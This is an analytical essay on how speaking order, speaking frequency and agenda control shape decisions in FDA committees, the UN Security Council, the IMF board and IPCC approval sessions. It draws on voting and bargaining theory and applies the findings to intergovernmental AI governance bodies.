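The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice when it is hard to decide whether to approve a new drug or medical device. Until 2007 the experts typically voted aloud, one after another. The agency worried that later voters were following earlier ones, so it switched to simultaneous voting. A footnote in its guidance cites the theory of herding behind the cascade models. The votes stayed public, as Urfalino and Costa (2010) note in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, but members could no longer see how others had voted before casting their own votes.

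*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* compares the transcripts of 563 meetings from before and after the switch, covering 1999 to 2016. About 45% of votes were unanimous under sequential voting, compared with 26% under simultaneous voting. The transcripts suggest that most of this drop came from changes in the discussion before the vote, rather than from experts no longer copying each other's votes. After the switch, members directed more of their questions to each other, shared the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics. Once the researchers account for that wider range, the direct effect of the voting method falls by more than half and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Their explanation is that experts can be less active in the discussion if they will hear everyone's reasons during the vote, but need to ask questions beforehand if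 they won't.

The recommendations may also have improved. The committees recommended slightly more drugs than before, but a smaller share of them later left the market or received the FDA's most serious safety warning.

Newham and Midjord (2018), in *Herd Behavior in FDA Committees*, give copying a larger role. They use over ten thousand votes from before and after the change to simultaneous voting. Experts who vote simultaneously can still agree because they have seen the same trial data, so their votes help show how much agreement to expect without copying. In another version of the work, *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, they estimate that around half of the panelists would vote against their own assessment if the earlier votes pointed the other way. The number who actually did so must be lower, because earlier votes often match the panelist's own assessment.

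These are better comparisons than those from the Federal Reserve, since the experts didn't choose the rule. But the FDA didn't randomly choose which committees would switch, so anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed. According to FDA Law Blog's *FDA Takes Several Steps to Strengthen the Advisory Committee Process*, the agency was also revising its rules on conflicts of interest and on who could serve, so the committee members may have been different. The drugs may also have become more contentious, which would produce both longer lists of topics and fewer unanimous votes.

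*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* comes closer than the evidence above to showing whether a particular early speaker had more influence. It examines one panel, on heart and circulation devices, at meetings from 1997 to 2005 where the vote was not unanimous. Seating determined the speaking order, and members who spoke later were significantly more likely to end up in the minority, even at meetings where the panel voted simultaneously.

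That fits the idea that early speakers persuade others and so end up on the winning side, but it doesn't fit a cascade, in which the last speakers should be the least likely to disagree. Seating could also explain it. For example, if officials put the statisticians at the far end of the table, the late speakers would have differed from the early ones before the discussion began.

*Voting behavior during FDA Medical Device Advisory Committee panel meetings* counted nearly 659,000 words spoken by 536 members at 49 meetings between 2011 and 2016. Members who spoke more were more likely to vote against the majority. They may have been arguing hard for a losing position.

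Only an experiment can fully separate the effect of when someone speaks from the effect of who they are. In the late 1980s, the psychologist James Davis and his colleagues ran experiments with mock juries in which they controlled the order of straw polls. They reported that the order could sway jurors when opinion was evenly split. Mock jurors are strangers with no reputation to protect and no real defendant to judge, so the size of the effect may be different in a standing committee.

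### Technical experts and instructed delegates

The four settings differ in how people got their place in the order, but in all of them people could change their minds.

| Setting | Was the order random? | Did members share a goal? | Could they change their minds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve committee | No; members signalled a preference and an official decided | Mostly, but they weighed inflation and unemployment differently | Yes |
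| Supreme Court | No; seniority | Partly; they answered the same legal question but differed in ideology | Yes |
| FDA committees | No; seating set the order on the device panel, and the 2007 change was not random either | Mostly; they judged whether a product was safe and worked | Yes |
| Mock juries | The experimenters controlled it | Yes; they had to reach a verdict | Yes |

The UN's scientific panel on AI looks most like an FDA committee, since its members are outside experts judging evidence that none of them can master alone. The FDA's experience suggests that how the panel makes its final decision could affect both how hard its members question each other beforehand and whether later speakers follow earlier ones.

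The Federal Reserve's inflation hawks are a poor stand-in for instructed delegates, even though they have strong preferences and rarely change position. In López-Moctezuma's estimates, the most hawkish member changed position in 13% of meetings and the most dovish in 43%. But 70% of all recommendations were for the high rate, so a hawk would mostly have heard colleagues agree with him, while a dove would mostly have heard them disagree. The doves also had strong preferences, but they still changed position.

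So these studies provide almost no direct evidence about delegates with fixed instructions. But governments don't have a position on everything. A foreign ministry may care a lot about whether testing is compulsory and have no view on which benchmarks count as a test. On the second question, its delegate has about as much freedom as an FDA panelist, and possibly much less expertise. Staff of the government institutes in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly discuss questions like that. Small countries with few AI specialists probably leave more of these gaps in their delegates' instructions than the United States or Britain do, so they may be the easiest for an early speaker to sway.

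## Do states that speak more get more of what they want?

A few states do much of the talking in international negotiations, and some states' stated wishes tend to appear in an organisation's later decisions. The evidence for these two findings comes mostly from separate studies, and nobody has shown that a state gets more because it speaks more. The evidence fits at least as well with strong states both speaking more and getting more of what they want.

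### Who uses the right to speak

Most international organisations give all member states the same right to speak, but across 520 international negotiations, states used this right very unequally. Powerful states spoke more, as did states with interests in many subjects and states that had joined many treaties. All states found it easier to speak in small organisations. The states that spoke least were small ones with no regional group to support them and no government process for preparing positions on time.

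All states have the right to speak, but to use it, officials must read the draft, work out what their country wants and get several ministries to agree before the discussion ends. One diplomat from a country with a weak administration described asking the capital for instructions and still waiting when the UN was already discussing the item. Another said that some governments have no position on certain resolutions because they never had to think about the issue.

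A state that rarely speaks can still be active. EU members at the UN work almost entirely through the EU, so counting how often each country speaks makes a member such as Estonia look less involved than it is. Powerful states can also be selective about which issues they speak on. According to another diplomat, China spoke on very few issues between 2002 and 2007, even though its economy was growing fast.

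How often a state speaks partly reflects its staff, money and interest in the subject, all of which could help it get what it wants even if it never spoke.

### Comparing speeches with resolutions

To find out whether speaking gives states influence, researchers need to compare what states said with what the organisation decided. Knapp does this for the UN Security Council in *Speech is silver, resolutions are gold* (2026). The Council has fifteen members, five of which are permanent and can veto resolutions. Knapp treated 15,000 speeches about humanitarian emergencies from 1990 to 2019 as statements of what each speaker wanted, and measured how closely each speech resembled the Council's resolutions.

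The measure is called cosine similarity. In its simplest form, a computer counts how often each word appears in two texts and calculates

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²),

where aᵢ is the number of times word i appears in the first text and bᵢ the number of times it appears in the second. Two texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and two texts with no words in common score 0.

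Suppose a resolution reads "demand safe access for aid convoys", and three states have spoken on the subject. Leaving out the word "for", they score as follows:

| | What the state said | Similarity to the resolution |
|---|---|---|
| State A | Demand safe access for aid convoys | 1 |
| State B | Never demand safe access for aid convoys | 0.91 |
| State C | Let relief trucks through unharmed | 0 |

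State B wanted the opposite of what the Council decided but scores 0.91, because five of its six words match. State C scores 0, even though it wanted the same thing as State A. Knapp's comparison is meant to capture meaning as well as wording, which should help it score State C correctly. State B is harder to score correctly, since people who disagree about aid convoys still use much the same vocabulary. Real speeches are much longer, so a single "never" matters less. Knapp also checked the approach in 74 interviews with diplomats.

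Better software wouldn't solve some of the other problems. A state that gets a paragraph deleted has had a large effect on the resolution, but there is no paragraph left to compare with its speech. A state that wanted what everyone else wanted will score well without having influenced anyone. And because members negotiate resolutions in private, a state that speaks in public after the text is settled may just be repeating it.

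With those limits, Knapp finds that influence is unequal, but that the five permanent members don't benefit uniformly. Which states do well varies with the item on the agenda, and there is tentative evidence that elected members have gained ground relative to the permanent ones. Delegations that write the draft are more likely to see their preferences in the resolution. The Council's presidents show no systematic benefit. (The journal published an erratum to the article about two weeks later, so anyone using the exact figures should read both.)

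The result for drafters makes sense, since their words stay in the text unless someone removes them. But the states that care most about a crisis may also be the most likely to volunteer to write the resolution, and they would presumably push hard for their preferences even if someone else wrote it.

The result for presidents is an average, which could hide an effect in some cases. In *Conditional Agenda-Setting in the UN Security Council*, Finke argues that presidents hold office too briefly to influence anything except urgent resolutions. If he is right, a study that pools urgent and routine resolutions could easily miss the effect.

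None of this tests whether speaking more often helps. Knapp uses speeches to find out what states want, so a state could speak twice a year and still score well. Frequent speakers also don't necessarily have formal power. UN officials were the sixth most frequent speaker in the Council between 1992 and 2023, with about as large a share of the speeches as each permanent member, but they have no vote or veto.

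### Speaking to the staff of the IMF

The timing is better for researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), where the speeches come before the decisions they are compared with. The IMF lends to countries in financial trouble and attaches conditions to the loans. Its staff negotiate each programme with the borrower, and an Executive Board of 24 directors representing the member states approves it. Richer members have more votes, but the directors rarely vote.

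Forster, Honig and Kentikelenis (2025), in *Formal governance matters*, collected every comment directors made in 3,111 discussions of individual developing countries between 1995 and 2015. The United States, Germany, Japan, France and Britain tended to intervene in line with their own trade and aid interests, and often referred to each other's remarks. When these five expressed a preference for market liberalisation in a country, that country's later loans came with more liberalising conditions.

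This is probably the closest anyone has come to showing that what powerful states say in a formal meeting predicts what the organisation does next, but it is still a correlation. If a country's state-owned companies are losing a lot of money, those losses may lead both the American director to call for privatisation and the staff to require it. Or the staff may know what Washington wants before the meeting.

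Forster (2023), in *Deliberating over development policy*, argues that directors don't spend much effort persuading one another, because most of them have instructions from home. They are instead talking to the staff, who will design the next loan. The staff already know roughly what the most powerful members want. They know less about whether, say, a small borrower's parliament would pass a pension reform, so a director who explains this is telling them something new.

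If that is right, speaking should help weak states more than strong ones. Forster tests a version of this by scoring 2,744 board meetings on how evenly the directors shared the discussion, how much they justified their claims and how respectfully they treated each other. He estimates the last two from the wording of their comments. Countries whose meetings scored higher received fewer binding conditions in later loans. This held when he left out the contributions of the United States and other powerful members, and when he controlled for how strict the directors present had been in the past.

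That doesn't prove the discussion caused the lighter conditions. A borrower that nobody is worried about will probably get both a calm discussion and a loan with light conditions. Some of the former directors he interviewed also said that instructions from home and US influence limited open debate.

Clegg (2012), in *Global governance behind closed doors*, is more pessimistic. He read the minutes of IMF board meetings from 1987 to 1998 about a programme of cheap loans to poor countries. Directors from lending countries wanted stricter conditions and wanted to use the IMF's gold to protect their money if borrowers defaulted. Directors from poorer countries argued against both. Hardly anyone changed position across the meetings. The managing director endorsed the lending countries' proposals when summing up the discussions, and the staff treated the summaries as instructions.

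Both findings could be right. Clegg studied a general policy with billions of dollars at stake, on which every government had a firm view. Forster's meetings were mostly about individual countries, where the details were less familiar and many directors had less to lose. Neither study found much sign of directors persuading each other during a meeting.

For AI, this suggests that it matters who writes the text after the speeches. At the Global Dialogue, the two co-chairs write the summary, so a small state doesn't need to convince 192 others to get something into it. It may be enough to tell the co-chairs something they didn't know, such as that the state has no laboratory that can run a test other states take for granted. It's less clear that repeating the point would help.

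### Climate summaries, line by line

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the nearest parallel to an intergovernmental science body for AI. Scientists write its reports, each more than a thousand pages long, and a much shorter summary for policymakers. Governments then discuss the summary and approve every sentence by consensus, with the scientists in the room (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016, *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*). The scientists can reject a change that the full report doesn't support, so governments have less freedom than they would when negotiating a treaty.

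Bayer, Crippa and colleagues (2024), in *Government participation in virtual negotiations*, counted how often each country intervened in the three approval sessions of 2021 and 2022. There are no transcripts, so they used the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, whose reporters attend the sessions and record who said what. India, Saudi Arabia and the United States accounted for 975 of 2,950 mentions, about a third. Several countries with sizeable delegations, including Argentina, Indonesia and Turkey, said very little. Bayer and colleagues warn that the counts do not measure whether an intervention succeeded. The reporters also focus on notable remarks, so the counts may omit some routine ones.

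Hughes (2024), in *The Politics of Approval*, finds a similar pattern in the same sessions. About 100 governments usually attend, and roughly 30 of them do most of the talking. But she argues that the number of interventions doesn't measure power over the text.

One reason is that some delegates achieve more each time they speak. David Warrilow, who represented Britain from 1995 to 2016, knew the science and the procedure, and could often suggest wording that had settled a similar dispute years earlier. Other delegates asked for his opinion, and he often chaired the smaller groups that worked on difficult passages. Hughes adds that experienced delegates like him may receive less detailed instructions, which leaves them freer to make deals.

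Another reason is that a state can benefit from someone else's objections. Saudi Arabia has objected to text on fossil fuels for decades. Hughes points out that other countries with deep interests in fossil fuels can let the Saudi delegation object and take the blame. A tally of speeches would show no objections from these countries, even when they got what they wanted.

A tally of mentions also doesn't separate wins from losses. In the 2022 session on cutting emissions, Saudi Arabia tried seven times to add the word "unabated" to sentences about emissions. "Unabated" usually refers to burning fossil fuels without capturing the carbon dioxide, so adding it would narrow the emissions that the summary says need to fall. Those attempts add seven to the Saudi count whether all of them succeeded or none did. Three Caribbean states had 165 mentions between them in the 2021 and 2022 sessions, often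 for supporting the scientists' text, but a sentence that survives after a delegate defends it might have survived anyway.

Some cases show which governments got what they wanted. In 2014, governments disagreed about whether a summary should group countries by income or keep the older division between developed and developing countries. Many developed countries wanted the income groups. Some developing countries with fast-growing emissions opposed them because the grouping could affect who had to cut emissions under the next climate agreement. A smaller group met over three days and failed to agree, so the governments deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs, which kept the income groups out of the summary, as their opponents had wanted.

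Rewriting a sentence seems harder than removing it. Quartz reported that in 2023 Saudi Arabia asked to delete the word "adverse" from one passage, but Denmark and Chile objected and the word stayed. A persistent objector can hold up a passage until everyone else would rather drop it, but that doesn't make them accept the objector's wording. In both cases, the ability to withhold agreement probably mattered more than the number of speeches.

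Accounts of the same 2023 session also give different impressions of how much the most active states achieved. The Japan Times (2023) reported that China, the United States and Saudi Arabia were among countries that "significantly altered" the summary. IISD, which publishes the *Earth Negotiations Bulletin*, wrote that no single delegation dominated. Both can be true, since several delegations can each change a lot without any of them dominating. Neither account shows how the summary would have differed if the most active delegations had kept quiet.

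The clearest disadvantage in these sessions may come from leaving early. *Contentious issues during IPCC's Synthesis Report approval* (Bose and Bomzan, 2023) reports that the 2023 session finished more than 48 hours late and that most delegates from developing countries had left before governments approved the summary. Carbon Brief's *IPCC report timeline still undecided after 'most difficult' meeting in China* describes small delegations also leaving a 2025 planning meeting before the final decisions. Hughes found that 104 of the 177 countries that had attended at least one of the sessions she counted typically sent a single delegate, who can't attend two side meetings at once or stay awake through a two-day overrun.

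The founding resolution of the UN's scientific panel on AI doesn't provide for governments to approve its reports line by line. If governments later asked for that power, the IPCC's experience suggests that around a third of them would take part actively, and that the rest would need help to stay until the end.

### Other reasons why speech and success might go together

If the states that spoke most at an AI meeting also got the most of what they wanted, power could explain both, just as it could for states that speak first. The IMF evidence has this problem, because the five states whose preferences predicted later conditions are also among those with the most votes and money. To separate the effect of speaking from the effect of power, a researcher could compare how much a state got of what it wanted on similar questions where it happened to speak more or less. But governments speak more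 about issues they care about, and they also lobby more on those issues outside the meeting, such as by phone, so this comparison wouldn't fully isolate the effect of speaking.

Delegates also speak to audiences at home. Ministers, industry groups and campaigners may want proof that their country objected to a rule, even if everyone in the room knows the objection will fail. State D, which spoke fourteen times in the invented Geneva meeting, could have been building a record to show its AI companies. Such speeches would weaken the link between speaking and success, because a state that expects to lose still has a good reason to object on the record.

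The strongest states may say little because they have already got what they wanted, perhaps by settling the matter privately or writing to the drafters. Mach and colleagues traced one climate summary through its whole revision and found that most of the changes linked to government review came before the approval session opened. A government whose comments were accepted at that stage had no need to raise them again in the meeting. Hughes calculates that nine of the ten countries that commented most on the draft of the 2007 summary on climate science together supplied 78% of the people who wrote it.

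Of these explanations, power makes speaking look more effective than it is, while speeches for home audiences and early private deals make it look less effective. Neither a weak nor a strong correlation between speaking and winning would therefore show whether speaking works.

The pandemic made it possible to partly separate the effect of speaking from the effect of a country's power. The IPCC held its 2021 and 2022 approval sessions online, mostly at hours that suited Europe. For one two-week session, only eight of the 106 negotiating hours fell within office hours in Vanuatu. Bayer and colleagues found that larger delegations generally intervened more, but that this advantage disappeared for countries in the most distant time zones. They looked only at how much countries took part. Because a country's time zone has little to do with its power, researchers could also check whether the wording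 that Pacific states favoured did worse online than at in-person sessions. That would be evidence that taking part matters, but it wouldn't isolate the effect of speaking, because delegates who miss the speeches overnight also miss the side meetings.

### Frequency is not order

None of these studies set out to test whether speaking early helps. Bayer and colleagues, Hughes, and the research on the 520 negotiations all count how often states intervene, but none systematically compares those counts with success. Knapp, Clegg, and Forster and colleagues compare what states said with what happened, and Forster's draft looks at how evenly directors shared the discussion. A state could speak most often but always speak last, so even a firm result about frequency wouldn't show whether speaking order matters.

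Brazil holds the best-known fixed place in any speaking order. By long custom, it is the first member state to speak in the general debate that opens the UN General Assembly's session each September, followed by the United States as host. Nobody seems to claim that this lets Brazil steer the Assembly, but the general debate gives the first speaker little to influence. Most leaders write their speeches before hearing Brazil's, and the debate doesn't end with a negotiated text. Brazil's example therefore doesn't show that going first would be useless in a negotiation.

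Larger states seem to attract more attention in the general debate. Djuve and Soyland mapped which states mention which others in their speeches, used the result as a measure of influence, and found that larger states were more central. They didn't test speaking order, and a state can also be mentioned often because others are criticising it.

The IPCC's rule on speaking order, which lets observers speak only after all the states have spoken, can't settle the matter either. QUNO, the Quakers' office at the UN, spoke 24 times under this rule at the 2023 session. If its suggestions did worse than those of governments, the reason might be that it spoke last or that observers can't block consensus.

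Better data already exist for the Security Council. Schoenfeld, Eckhard and colleagues (2019) published 65,393 speeches from 1995 to 2017 in *The UN Security Council debates* and recorded each speech's place in its meeting. A researcher could combine these data with Knapp's method to test whether a state's speeches resemble the resolution more closely when it speaks second than when it speaks twelfth. The comparison would be most convincing for meetings where members drew lots for their speaking order.

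Council members often agree on a resolution's text before they give their public speeches. Speaking order could change the resolution only while they are still negotiating it, which they do in private.

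## What does control of the agenda allow a member to do?

Control of the agenda can help a member even if no delegate changes position, whereas speaking first helps only if listeners change theirs. A chair can get different results from the same delegates, with the same fixed positions, by asking them different questions or asking the same questions in a different order. In principle, then, agenda-setting theory should fit instructed delegates better than the theory of speaking order does. But researchers developed most of agenda-setting theory for bodies that decide by majority vote, and some of its most dramatic results don't hold under consensus.

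### Choosing the order of the votes

Suppose three equally large groups of states disagree about whether an AI body should work on testing models before release, monitoring them afterwards or reporting incidents.

| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers | Testing | Monitoring | Reporting |
| Monitors | Monitoring | Reporting | Testing |
| Reporters | Reporting | Testing | Monitoring |

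Testing beats monitoring by two groups to one. Monitoring beats reporting by the same margin, and reporting beats testing. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so every option loses to another.

If the chair holds a vote between two options and then puts the winner against the third, the option introduced last wins. A chair from the group that favors testing would therefore start with monitoring against reporting. Monitoring would win that vote and then lose to testing.

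That order works for the chair if everyone votes sincerely, but the monitors may look ahead and see that monitoring will lose the second vote to testing, their last choice. If they vote for reporting in the first round instead, it wins and then beats testing, which leaves the chair with her last choice.

With voters like these, the chair should have left monitoring for the second vote. The first vote is then between testing and reporting, and everyone can see that reporting would lose to monitoring in the second. The members who favor reporting therefore vote for testing, which wins both rounds. This order is also safer for the chair because if everyone voted sincerely, she would still get monitoring, her second choice.

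Some disagreements do not produce a circle. If the five states that want a testing rule of strictness 5, 6, 8, 10 and 13 each prefer whichever proposal is closer to their own number, three of them prefer 8 to any higher number, and three prefer it to any lower one. So 8 wins however the chair arranges the votes, as long as it is one of the options.

The chair's power returns if the states also disagree about something else, such as how many models the rule should cover. McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proves that when options differ in two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other. The proof requires that members' preferences change smoothly as a proposal changes, and that no two members have the same preferences, even over a small range of options. It also doesn't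 apply in the rare case where one option beats or ties all the others. McKelvey points out that the chain can even end at an option that every member likes less than some alternative. If members voted sincerely, a chair who knew their preferences could therefore choose a series of votes that led to almost any outcome.

### Two votes to take nearly everything

This is easiest to see when members are dividing something up. Suppose three states share 100 hours on a supercomputer. X, the chair, has 34 hours, and Y and Z have 33 each. X proposes 66 hours for itself, 34 for Y and none for Z, which passes with votes from X and Y. X then proposes 99 hours for itself, none for Y and one for Z, and this time X and Z vote yes. Each vote made two of the three states better off, and X now has nearly all the hours.

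Y should have anticipated this. If X had to announce both proposals in advance, Y and Z would defeat both, because they would know that passing the first leads to 99 hours for X, whereas if they reject it, the second will lose to the original split.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) shows that strategic voting of this kind may not greatly reduce a chair's power if the chair can choose each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Theorists had long thought that it did. In the computer example, if X lost the first vote, it would have one proposal left and could use it to offer Y 34 hours and Z none, which Y would accept. If Z expects this, it votes for a first proposal that gives it nothing, because passing that proposal leads to one hour for Z in the end and rejecting it leads to none.

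Ali and colleagues prove that a chair with enough rounds always gets her favourite outcome if, for every other outcome, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer to it. Dividing a fixed pool meets this condition, and so do nearly all policy questions with three or more dimensions under the standard assumptions about preferences. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* similarly finds that agendas have more influence, even over strategic voters, when the chair can use all the agenda types that parliaments commonly allow.

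But the chair's power depends on being able to pass a proposal over a member's objection. When there is something to divide, the result of Ali and colleagues extends to any voting rule under which no single member has a veto. Under consensus, every member has a veto, so Y would object to losing its hours and the split would stay as it was.

The chair's control of the agenda under majority rule also has practical limits. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, point out that the chair has to know what all the members want, and that members have to vote for changes they only slightly prefer. The chair may also need a very long agenda.

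The minimum number of votes a chair needs to reach a distant policy depends on where members' ideal policies lie on a map. In every direction, a line can be drawn with no more than half of the members on either side. The smallest circle that touches all these lines is small if members' positions balance around a central point. A single vote can't move the outcome further from the circle's centre by more than the circle's diameter. If the diameter is one unit and the chair wants to get from the centre to a policy twenty units away, she needs at least twenty votes, and delegates would probably start to question her aim during a sequence that long.

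### A flying club's new aircraft

The best-known attempt to use this theory was in a large flying club that was choosing which aircraft to buy. Plott and Levine (1978) write in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* that they belonged to the club, had preferences about the fleet and had an opportunity to shape the agenda. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about those and were going to decide by majority vote at a single meeting.

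Plott and Levine also ran experiments with committees whose agendas they controlled. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, controlling only the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision, but they didn't know how wide that range was. The flying club was a favourable case for agenda control because its members had far too many options to compare in one evening and no second meeting at which to change their minds.

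Members may not notice that someone is steering them. Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods* studied how a designer could use subcommittees, chairs and voting rules to steer groups towards a preferred decision. Game theory predicted the groups' choices accurately, and the participants thought the procedure was fair. So a lack of complaints is poor evidence that nobody has manipulated the agenda.

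### Take it or leave it

A member can also gain from being the only one allowed to make a proposal. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) considers officials, such as school superintendents, who propose a budget that local voters can only approve or reject. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a fallback that the law sets in advance. In Oregon at the time, a school district's fallback was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. Some districts had a reasonable fallback and others a very low one, and the difference had little to do with what their schools currently needed.

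The officials in the model want to spend as much as possible. Voters prefer less, but they will accept a budget that is too high if the fallback is worse.

The same logic applies to the five states. Suppose the state that wants 13 makes the only proposal, and the others accept anything that is no worse for them than the fallback. If the fallback is a weak existing rule of strictness 4, it is one point below the ideal of the state that wants 5, so that state will accept anything up to 6. In general, a state will accept a rule as far above its ideal as the fallback is below it.

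| | Wants 5 | Wants 6 | Wants 8 | Wants 10 | Wants 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule it will accept if the fallback is 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 22 |
| Strictest rule it will accept if the fallback is 0 | 10 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 26 |

Under majority rule, the proposer needs two other votes. If the fallback is 4, the easiest votes to win are those of the states that want 8 and 10, and both will accept 12. Under consensus, the proposer needs every vote, including that of the state that won't go above 6, so the most it can get is 6.

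When the fallback is 0, meaning no rule at all, the proposer gets the 13 it wants under majority rule but only 10 under consensus.

If the mildest state made the proposal instead, it would propose 5, and all the others would accept because they prefer 5 to either fallback. The difference between the two proposers' results shows how much the right to propose is worth.

| Fallback | Decision rule | Mildest state proposes | Strictest state proposes | Difference |
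|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Majority | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| 4 | Consensus | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| 0 | Majority | 5 | 13 | 8 |
| 0 | Consensus | 5 | 10 | 5 |

Requiring consensus limits what a proposer can get adopted, but the limit is looser when failing to agree would leave members worse off. Under consensus, it hardly matters who drafts the text if a weak rule is already in place, but it matters a lot if there is no rule.

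A state that dislikes regulation can therefore gain by supporting a weak rule early, before a strict state gets the chance to write the only proposal. The mildest state ends up with a rule of 6 if there was already a weak rule, and a rule of 10 if there was none. Romer and Rosenthal found the same kind of paradox in their model, where a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can impose some tax without asking them.

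States won't all have the same fallback, because each would keep its own law if the talks failed. Suppose the mildest state has a domestic law of strictness 4, the others have no law, and each cares only about the rule that applies at home. Under consensus, the mildest state still won't accept more than 6, so everyone gets a rule of 6. Under majority rule, the proposer ignores the mildest state and gets 13. A good fallback therefore helps a state much more when the others need its consent.

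The model gives the proposer two advantages that a real proposer may lack. First, the proposer knows exactly what every state will accept. If the mildest state actually wanted 4.9 and the fallback was 0, its limit would be 9.8, so a proposal of 10 would fail and leave no rule. Second, the proposer never makes another offer. In a real negotiation, a state that refuses 10 might reasonably expect an offer of 7 the next morning, since the proposer would much rather have 7 than nothing. Holding out for a better offer is harder on the last evening of a conference.

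### When somebody else might propose next

*Bargaining in Legislatures* (Baron and Ferejohn, 1989) models a body in which the right to propose can pass to someone else. The body picks a member at random to propose how to divide a fixed amount, and the others can accept or reject the proposal but not amend it. If it fails, the body picks again, and the delay leaves everyone worse off.

Suppose five states are dividing 100 hours of computer time, and each failed proposal uses up a tenth of the hours. Before the body picks a proposer, all five have the same prospects, so each expects an average of 20 hours. After one failure, only 90 hours remain, and the average falls to 18. A state will therefore accept 18 now. Under majority rule, the first proposer gives 18 hours each to two states, nothing to the other two, and keeps 64. If all five had to agree, it would give 18 to each of the others and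 keep 28.

For a group of *n* members, where *n* is odd and a fraction δ of the value survives each delay, the first proposer's share is

1 − δ(n − 1)/2n under majority rule, and

1 − δ(n − 1)/n if everyone must agree.

Under majority rule, the first proposer always keeps more than half of what is being divided, however large the group is. If everyone must agree, the proposer's advantage comes entirely from delay making an agreement less valuable. If delay doesn't reduce the value (δ = 1), the proposer gets the same share as everyone else.

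Baranski and Morton (2020), in *The Determinants of Multilateral Bargaining*, collected the data from all the laboratory experiments on the majority version through 2018. The results broadly matched the model. Proposers asked for more than they offered others, most groups agreed without delay, and the most common winning coalition was the smallest one that could pass a proposal. People came closer to the model's predictions when they had experience or could talk to each other. But they also retaliated after a failed proposal, whereas in the model people ignore what has already happened. Delegates who have to work with the same people for ten years have even more reason to remember how others treated them in earlier rounds.

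*Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining* also tested unanimity. In these experiments, first proposals failed more often when everyone had to agree and when groups were larger, so these groups lost more to delay. That matters for AI bodies, which may need the agreement of forty or even 193 states. The model predicts immediate agreement under any rule, so it leaves out the delay that comes with protecting every member.

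### Keeping a question closed

A gatekeeper can affect the outcome without making a proposal. Suppose a body already has a testing rule of strictness 11, and the state that wants 13 decides whether to reopen it. If the state reopens the rule and the others can amend it freely by majority vote, the rule will fall to 8, so the state keeps the subject off the agenda. It would do the same for any existing rule between 8 and 18, because those are all closer to 13 than 8 is. If the existing rule were below 8, the state would reopen it.

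A member who controls the agenda can block a proposal more easily than they can get their preferred result. In the committees modelled in *The Existence of Institutional Equilibria and the Possibility of Manipulation*, the chair has limited power to get a particular option approved, but can effectively veto any option that is worse for the chair than the status quo.

Under consensus, a member could block the change from 11 to 8 without this power, but it would have to do so in front of everyone else, possibly after months of talks. If the subject never reaches the agenda, the member doesn't have to explain itself, and its opponents may never find out how many others agreed with them. Gatekeeping can also give influence to someone without a veto. An official who prepares a meeting's programme can't object to the final text but may be able to leave a subject out.

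Few international assemblies give their leaders complete control over the agenda, though, and in several, a group of members can propose an item together. A single gatekeeper can keep an item off the agenda there only if the other members accept this or fail to notice.

### What diplomats can do about it

Members of international bodies can usually propose changes to a text, which makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer hard to sustain. If the five states decided by majority and could amend freely, one of them would move to replace 12 with 8, and 8 would win.

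Amendments don't necessarily remove all of the proposer's advantage. Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) tested the Baron and Ferejohn model in the laboratory with and without amendments. When members could amend proposals, agreements took longer and shares were more equal, but proposers still got more than their partners. In *Open Rule Legislative Bargaining*, Britz and Gersbach reanalysed the theory and found that allowing amendments tends to cause longer delays and less equal shares than Baron and Ferejohn predicted.

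A member also needs support for its amendment. In 2014, Cuba tried to soften a UN resolution on human rights in North Korea by replacing two paragraphs about crimes against humanity. The committee rejected the amendment by 77 votes to 40, with 50 abstentions, and the General Assembly later adopted the resolution.

Under consensus, the right to amend doesn't determine which state will concede. If failing to agree means having no rule, all five states would accept anything from 5 to 10. The mildest state can propose 5 as easily as the strictest can propose 10, and there is no special reason to choose either number. The drafter has an advantage if delegates treat the existing draft as the starting point, but that depends on how chairs and drafters behave in practice, which can't be determined from the model.

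States can also link one issue to another. Suppose the fallback is 4 and the strictest state wants more than the 6 it can get under consensus. It could offer the mildest state free computer time in return for accepting 8. Consensus therefore limits what a proposer can get without compensating other states, and rich states can offer more compensation.

Under majority rule, linking issues also helps the chair because having more issues makes it easier to find a different majority for each step. Ali and colleagues show that a chair can gain even from adding an issue on which she already has what she wants. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, a laboratory experiment by Fischbacher and Schudy, suggests that members may tolerate a chair who uses the agenda to her own advantage. Committees voted on a series of proposals, and in some of them a chair chose the order. Chairs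 chose orders that suited themselves, but members still traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals. Members did little to punish the chairs, who returned favours more often than other members did.

Members can also defend themselves against the chair by delaying. The chair's degree of power in the supercomputer example depended on everyone knowing which vote would be the last. Ali and colleagues note that in earlier models, where talks can continue forever, the possibility of reopening a decision severely limits the chair. They conclude that a chair benefits from a deadline and may want to invent one. A delegate who suspects this can ask why the text has to be finished tonight. But delay is easier for states that want something close to the fallback. If the fallback is 4, the state that wants 5 can wait for years far more comfortably than the state that wants 13.

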